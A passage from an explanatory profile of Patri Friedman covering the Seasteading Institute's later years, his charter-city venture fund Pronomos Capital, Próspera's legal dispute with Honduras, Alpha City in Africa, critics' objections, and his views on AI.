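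After Friedman stepped down as director, the institute looked for a country that would host a floating city in its waters. In January 2017 Hencken signed a memorandum with French Polynesia for a settlement in a lagoon, to be built by a spinoff company called Blue Frontiers, but local opposition defeated the plan in 2018. Friedman was on the institute's board at the time but, according to Reason, no longer worked on its projects. In early 2019 Chad Elwartowski and Supranee Thepdet moved into a small floating cabin 14 nautical miles off Phuket, Thailand. gCaptain's *Thai Navy Tows Home of Fugitive American Seasteader* reported that a company called Ocean Builders had paid for and built the cabin. According to Simpson, the company planned to sell twenty more. The couple left before the Thai navy raided the cabin that April. Friedman's only documented role was to issue a statement as chairman.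 In the Seasteading Institute's *Floating Islands Leader Urges Leniency for Offshore Couple* (2019), he asked Thailand for compassion and said the institute had "no involvement with building or launching projects like this one."

The Thai case is a problem for Friedman's 2009 argument that a seastead could avoid interference by banning a few things, such as terrorism and drug exports. Thailand accused the couple of neither. It sent its navy against their cabin because it lay within 200 miles of the coast, where Thailand claimed jurisdiction, and charged them with violating its sovereignty. Friedman compared this to "charging someone with a capital crime for not registering their car." But the outcome supports his earlier advice that a seastead should lie 200 miles out or have an agreement with the coastal state.

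His formal ties to the institute loosened after that. A tax filing published by ProPublica lists him as unpaid chairman, while Quirk, by then president, earned $85,000. The 2021 filing, reproduced by Intellispect, lists Titus Gebel as chairman and Friedman (spelt "Freeman") as an ordinary board member. By June 2025, the institute's *Our Team* page no longer listed him as a director. In late 2019, a few months after leaving Google to work full time on Pronomos, he told Bloomberg Businessweek that seasteading had been an invaluable experiment, but also "baggage."

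## Pronomos Capital, Africa and his views on AI, 2019–2026

Friedman founded Pronomos Capital, a venture fund, in 2019, the year he left Google for the second time. It invests in young companies that aim to build and run cities. In a 2020 podcast quoted in The Daily Beast's *The New VC Idea That Surely Won’t Backfire*, he called it "the first venture fund dedicated to charter cities."

Pronomos had raised at least $13.3 million by December 2023, according to The Daily Beast. ClubStead, the Seasteading Institute's floating hotel, would have cost about seven times as much, so Pronomos cannot pay for a city by itself. It invests early, and when a company needs more money than it can provide, it invites outside investors into later rounds through a syndicate, a group formed for a single deal.

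The fund's profile on AngelList, a website that matches start-ups with investors, lists six backers: Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen, Balaji Srinivasan, Naval Ravikant, Joe Lonsdale and Tim Ferriss. The Daily Beast confirms Thiel and Andreessen, and InsideHook's *A Startup Linked to Peter Thiel* also reports Thiel's support. The only source for the other four is the fund's own profile. Pronomos's website does not list investors, but it lists Srinivasan and Ravikant as advisers.

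Another adviser, Michael Gibson, worked for the Thiel Foundation and sits on the Seasteading Institute's board. Taavi Kotka was the Estonian government's first chief information officer. Tom W. Bell, a law professor, created Ulex, an "open source" legal system. Bell later joined Friedman's venture in Africa, as did Bradford Cross, a partner in the fund.

The Covid-19 pandemic began within months of the fund's launch. Friedman told Becker that it was a "huge tailwind" for his movement because it showed people how badly existing institutions worked.

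### How a company-run city works

Friedman describes the arrangement as licensing a country's sovereignty, and the product as a "real estate-plus-government business." It works roughly as follows:

1. A host state passes a law that lets an operator write some of the rules for a defined area. The state usually keeps its constitution, criminal law and treaties in force there.
2. The operator acquires land, either by buying it or through a joint venture with the government.
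3. It writes the local rules on matters such as labour, zoning, medicine and finance. It also builds infrastructure and recruits the first employers.
4. It collects rents, taxes and fees, and its land becomes more valuable if people and businesses come.
5. Investors such as Pronomos own shares in the operator and profit if its value rises.

Friedman's favourite precedents are Britain's offshore jurisdictions, such as Guernsey and Bermuda. Britain handles defence and most treaties, which are expensive, and leaves local governments free to write laws that attract foreign customers. He told Becker that this arrangement is "almost like an incubator" for new jurisdictions. He also admires the Dubai International Financial Centre, a district with its own corporate and commercial law.

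He has changed his mind about what makes such a city succeed. He originally planned to find a national law that blocked a profitable business, obtain a local exemption, and build the city around that business. He now thinks finding customers, partners, capital and workers matters more. This is a concession, because competitive governance is based on the idea that bad rules are the main thing holding places back.

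Friedman would like to see a new kind of passport. A country would work with a company to sell travel documents for $25,000, with full background checks but without citizenship or a vote. The passport's success would depend on other countries accepting it at their borders.

### What stops the state from taking it back

An operator that has spent years building a city is vulnerable to a change of government. Friedman relies on investor-state arbitration, a system of international tribunals, instead of movable homes to protect against this risk. The best-known forum is the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group.

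Friedman says other countries enforce an award against the losing state's bank accounts and property, but not its embassies, military assets or art. He argues that rulers accept this because "sovereigns want to be able to bind themselves." In his view, a government that could break any promise would struggle to attract a mining company, let alone a city builder.

Collecting an ICSID award is harder than Friedman makes it sound. Member states must treat an award as a final judgment of their own courts, but each country's law still determines which foreign state assets are immune from seizure. A company that wins can therefore spend years looking for assets it is allowed to seize.

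He thinks cities are also protected because their wealth depends on their rules. A government can seize a mine and keep the ore, but if it seizes a city and changes the rules, it destroys the wealth it wanted. His example is Hong Kong, where China restricted political freedom but preserved most of the economic system. However, Hong Kong was already rich when China took it over. Every new city starts with few residents and little revenue, which gives a hostile government much less reason to hold back.

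### Próspera

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has tested these ideas further than any other project. The Venezuelan-American businessman Erick Brimen founded it under the 2013 ZEDE law, and Pronomos is an investor. According to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a report critical of the zones, Próspera was the first ZEDE to open, almost seven years after the law passed.

Honduran criminal law, treaties and the constitution apply in Próspera, but it writes nearly all of its other law. Friedman told Becker that it has about "80% autonomy," and called this "a made up number." In 2021, the Supreme Court created a special jurisdiction for the ZEDEs modeled on common law, which is foreign to Honduran legal tradition.

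Próspera's population is harder to establish than the number of people who have signed up, because it runs e-residency and tax residency programmes and a count of its residents can include people who live elsewhere. Friedman calls Próspera a working prototype that "hasn't scaled."

Próspera's legal position has been in dispute since the Castro government repealed the ZEDE law in 2022. Its parent company took Honduras to ICSID with a claim that El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) puts at $10.7 billion, roughly a quarter of Honduras's annual GDP. In 2024 the Supreme Court declared the ZEDE regime unconstitutional and Honduras left ICSID, but the case was still advancing in June 2026.

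Nasry Asfura became president in January 2026, and his government has been friendlier to foreign investors. Honduras ratified the ICSID convention again that July, as ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026) reported, and its membership resumed on August 16. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) quoted the president of the central bank as saying that membership provides "clear rules." This supports Friedman's claim that states want to be able to bind themselves. But ICSID serves every kind of foreign investor, so rejoining it was not an endorsement of the zones.

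The government's dealings with Próspera itself have been contradictory. Pineda (2026) reports in *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, that the economic development secretary signed an agreement with Jorge Colindres, Próspera's technical secretary, on July 17. The agreement recognised the zone as a partner in dealing with international investors. Pineda strongly opposes the zone, and either party might describe the terms differently.

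Two months later, the office that represents the Honduran state in court filed a criminal complaint accusing Colindres and a second man, Alberto Hernández Franks, of treason and usurping public functions. Próspera had sworn in Hernández as its "civil prosecutor." The office's head, Dagoberto Aspra, argued that the Supreme Court had voided the ZEDE framework from the start, so no appointment under it was valid (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). Public prosecutors decide whether to pursue such complaints.

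Próspera replied the next day by proposing talks with Aspra's office and other institutions (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). The National Anti-Corruption Council had already asked for talks. Its director, Gabriela Castellanos, called the court's ruling a starting point that left matters unresolved (Ortega, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede*, 2026).

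By late 2026 Próspera was doing business without a secure legal basis. In July it had agreed to work on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA (La Prensa, *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación*, 2026). In September, Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026) warned investors that the special zones "remain legally void." The arbitrators planned to inspect Próspera's investments in Roatán and the mainland city of La Ceiba in October.

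Friedman's description of the legal situation in 2026 was too optimistic. He told Becker that Próspera operated under a programme "in the Honduran constitution," and that he didn't think his movement faced real legal obstacles. The Supreme Court had struck down that programme two years earlier. Próspera's investors may still win a large sum in arbitration, but the arbitration has not restored the zone's legal basis.

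### Praxis, Itana and Alpha City

Pronomos has also invested in Praxis, which wants to build a new city but has no fixed site. Around the time of Donald Trump's second election, Praxis was promoting Greenland as a location, according to InsideHook.

Itana, another investment, is a business district for technology and service companies in the Lekki Free Zone near Lagos, Nigeria. It relies on Nigeria's existing free-zone rules, so it needs much less from its host country than Próspera did. In Friedman's terms, it also controls less of the legal codebase.

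Friedman now spends much of his time on Alpha City, a company that negotiates with African governments to create charter cities. Cross is its chief executive, and Bell wrote the model zone law that it asks partner countries to adopt. Alpha City's page *Join The Early Access List* says that the company signed deals with three African countries in its first twelve months, and that those countries earmarked 100 square kilometres of land worth over $1 billion. The company planned to begin in Portuguese-speaking countries. Its team includes Jackilina Soares, a former executive director of the central bank of São Tomé and Príncipe.

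Alpha City expected its first national law and land grant by the end of 2024 and construction in 2025. When Friedman spoke to Becker in 2026, he said Africa was his main focus but did not name a country that had passed a law or a site where construction had begun.

The company's long-term target is $100 billion in annual economic output, which assumes 10 million residents producing $10,000 each. It points out that they would make up only about 1% of the growth it expects in Africa's urban population by 2050, but this small percentage makes the target look easier than it is. If all 10 million lived on the land earmarked so far, there would be 100,000 people per square kilometre, more than twice the density of the city of Manila. Alpha City describes that land as enough only for its "initial builds," so it would need many more agreements like the three it has announced. The calculation also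 omits the hardest part, giving the first few thousand people a reason to come.

Friedman told Becker that "there hasn't been a success story yet" and gave two main reasons. Few people can found a company this difficult, and those who can could do almost anything else. Many projects are also "dead in the water" because they are built on ideas about law and have no local source of income. He expects stronger founders to enter the field once somebody proves that it works.

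### Objections to private cities

Critics in Honduras object first to the loss of democratic control. Pineda calls Próspera an enclave state inside an already weakened state, with courts and powers that compete with those of Honduras. Voters had no direct say over the committee that supervised the ZEDEs. Tercera Información points out that the executive chose its members, all of them close allies of President Juan Orlando Hernández.

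Friedman replies that people can choose whether to live in a zone. He compares leaving a society to changing a service provider or ending a relationship, and sees nothing immoral in it. He even praises the US exit tax, which taxes the unrealised gains of people who give up citizenship, because it settles what they owe and then leaves them free. Brimen has similarly argued that landowners join Próspera voluntarily, and he has pledged not to accept land that the government expropriates.

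These answers are stronger for people who move to a zone than for those already living next to it. Pineda writes that Próspera is promoting investment at Satuyé, in La Ceiba, on Garifuna land without consulting the Garifuna. He also expects new tourist and industrial districts to compete with existing communities for water and energy. A promise not to expropriate land does not resolve either complaint, and the neighbours cannot switch governance providers without leaving home.

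The charge of neocolonialism concerns who writes the rules and who benefits. The Daily Beast describes the fund's projects as privately owned cities in developing countries where investors can experiment with new forms of business. Friedman makes the charge easier to argue when he calls Britain's offshore network an "Empire model" and says it is highly relevant to charter cities. He means English common law and local autonomy, but the phrase is also a reminder of how Britain acquired those territories.

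Alpha City responds by offering host governments a share in joint ventures and promising broad local participation. In spring 2026, NS Nodes' *Nodes Digest #11* reported Cross's further argument that host countries keep "top-level liability" for what happens in a zone, so operators have to represent their government partners responsibly. That gives operators a duty to the government, but residents and neighbours still need some way to enforce it.

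Próspera's $10.7 billion claim against Honduras raises the problem of pressure on poor states. Hondurans elected Castro after she campaigned against the ZEDEs, and her government's repeal exposed the country to the claim. The government that grants a zone is rarely the one that has to deal with the consequences. Friedman would reply that Honduras made a promise, and that every country benefits when such promises are binding. He also says that his movement is too small to fight governments and has to fit in and find allies. But an arbitration system strong enough to protect investors from a dishonest ruler will also make it expensive for voters to reverse a decision they never supported. Friedman's case depends on the danger to investors being worse than the danger to voters, which is hard to argue in Honduras, where Congress had replaced judges to get the zones approved.

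### Views on AI

Friedman has served on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation that supports using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. "We are in the AI soft takeoff now," he told Becker in 2026. A soft takeoff is a gradual rise in AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, over years rather than so fast that people have little time to react, as in a hard takeoff. As part of his evidence, he said that OpenClaw, an AI agent he had been using for six weeks, was changing his life. He sees possible outcomes ranging from abundance, with a basic income for everyone because robots produce so much, to "AI killing us all," but he did not say how likely he thought each was. He expects AI to favour people who take initiative, and he thinks faster change strengthens the case for institutions that can adapt. He is also wary of assuming that technology will bring freedom.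 He thinks people who want decentralisation tend to notice how a new tool helps their cause and overlook how it helps the other side.

AI may also give his African cities a source of income. Parts of East Africa have large, cheap and mostly unused geothermal resources, which Friedman thinks are ideal for powering data centres that train AI models. The operator could sell computing to customers abroad, so the project would not need a large local market for electricity. The idea fits poorly with Alpha City's original focus on Portuguese-speaking countries, because the region's best-known geothermal fields are in Kenya and Ethiopia. Data centres could cover a new city's early costs, but they employ few people once built, so they would not give many residents a reason to move there.
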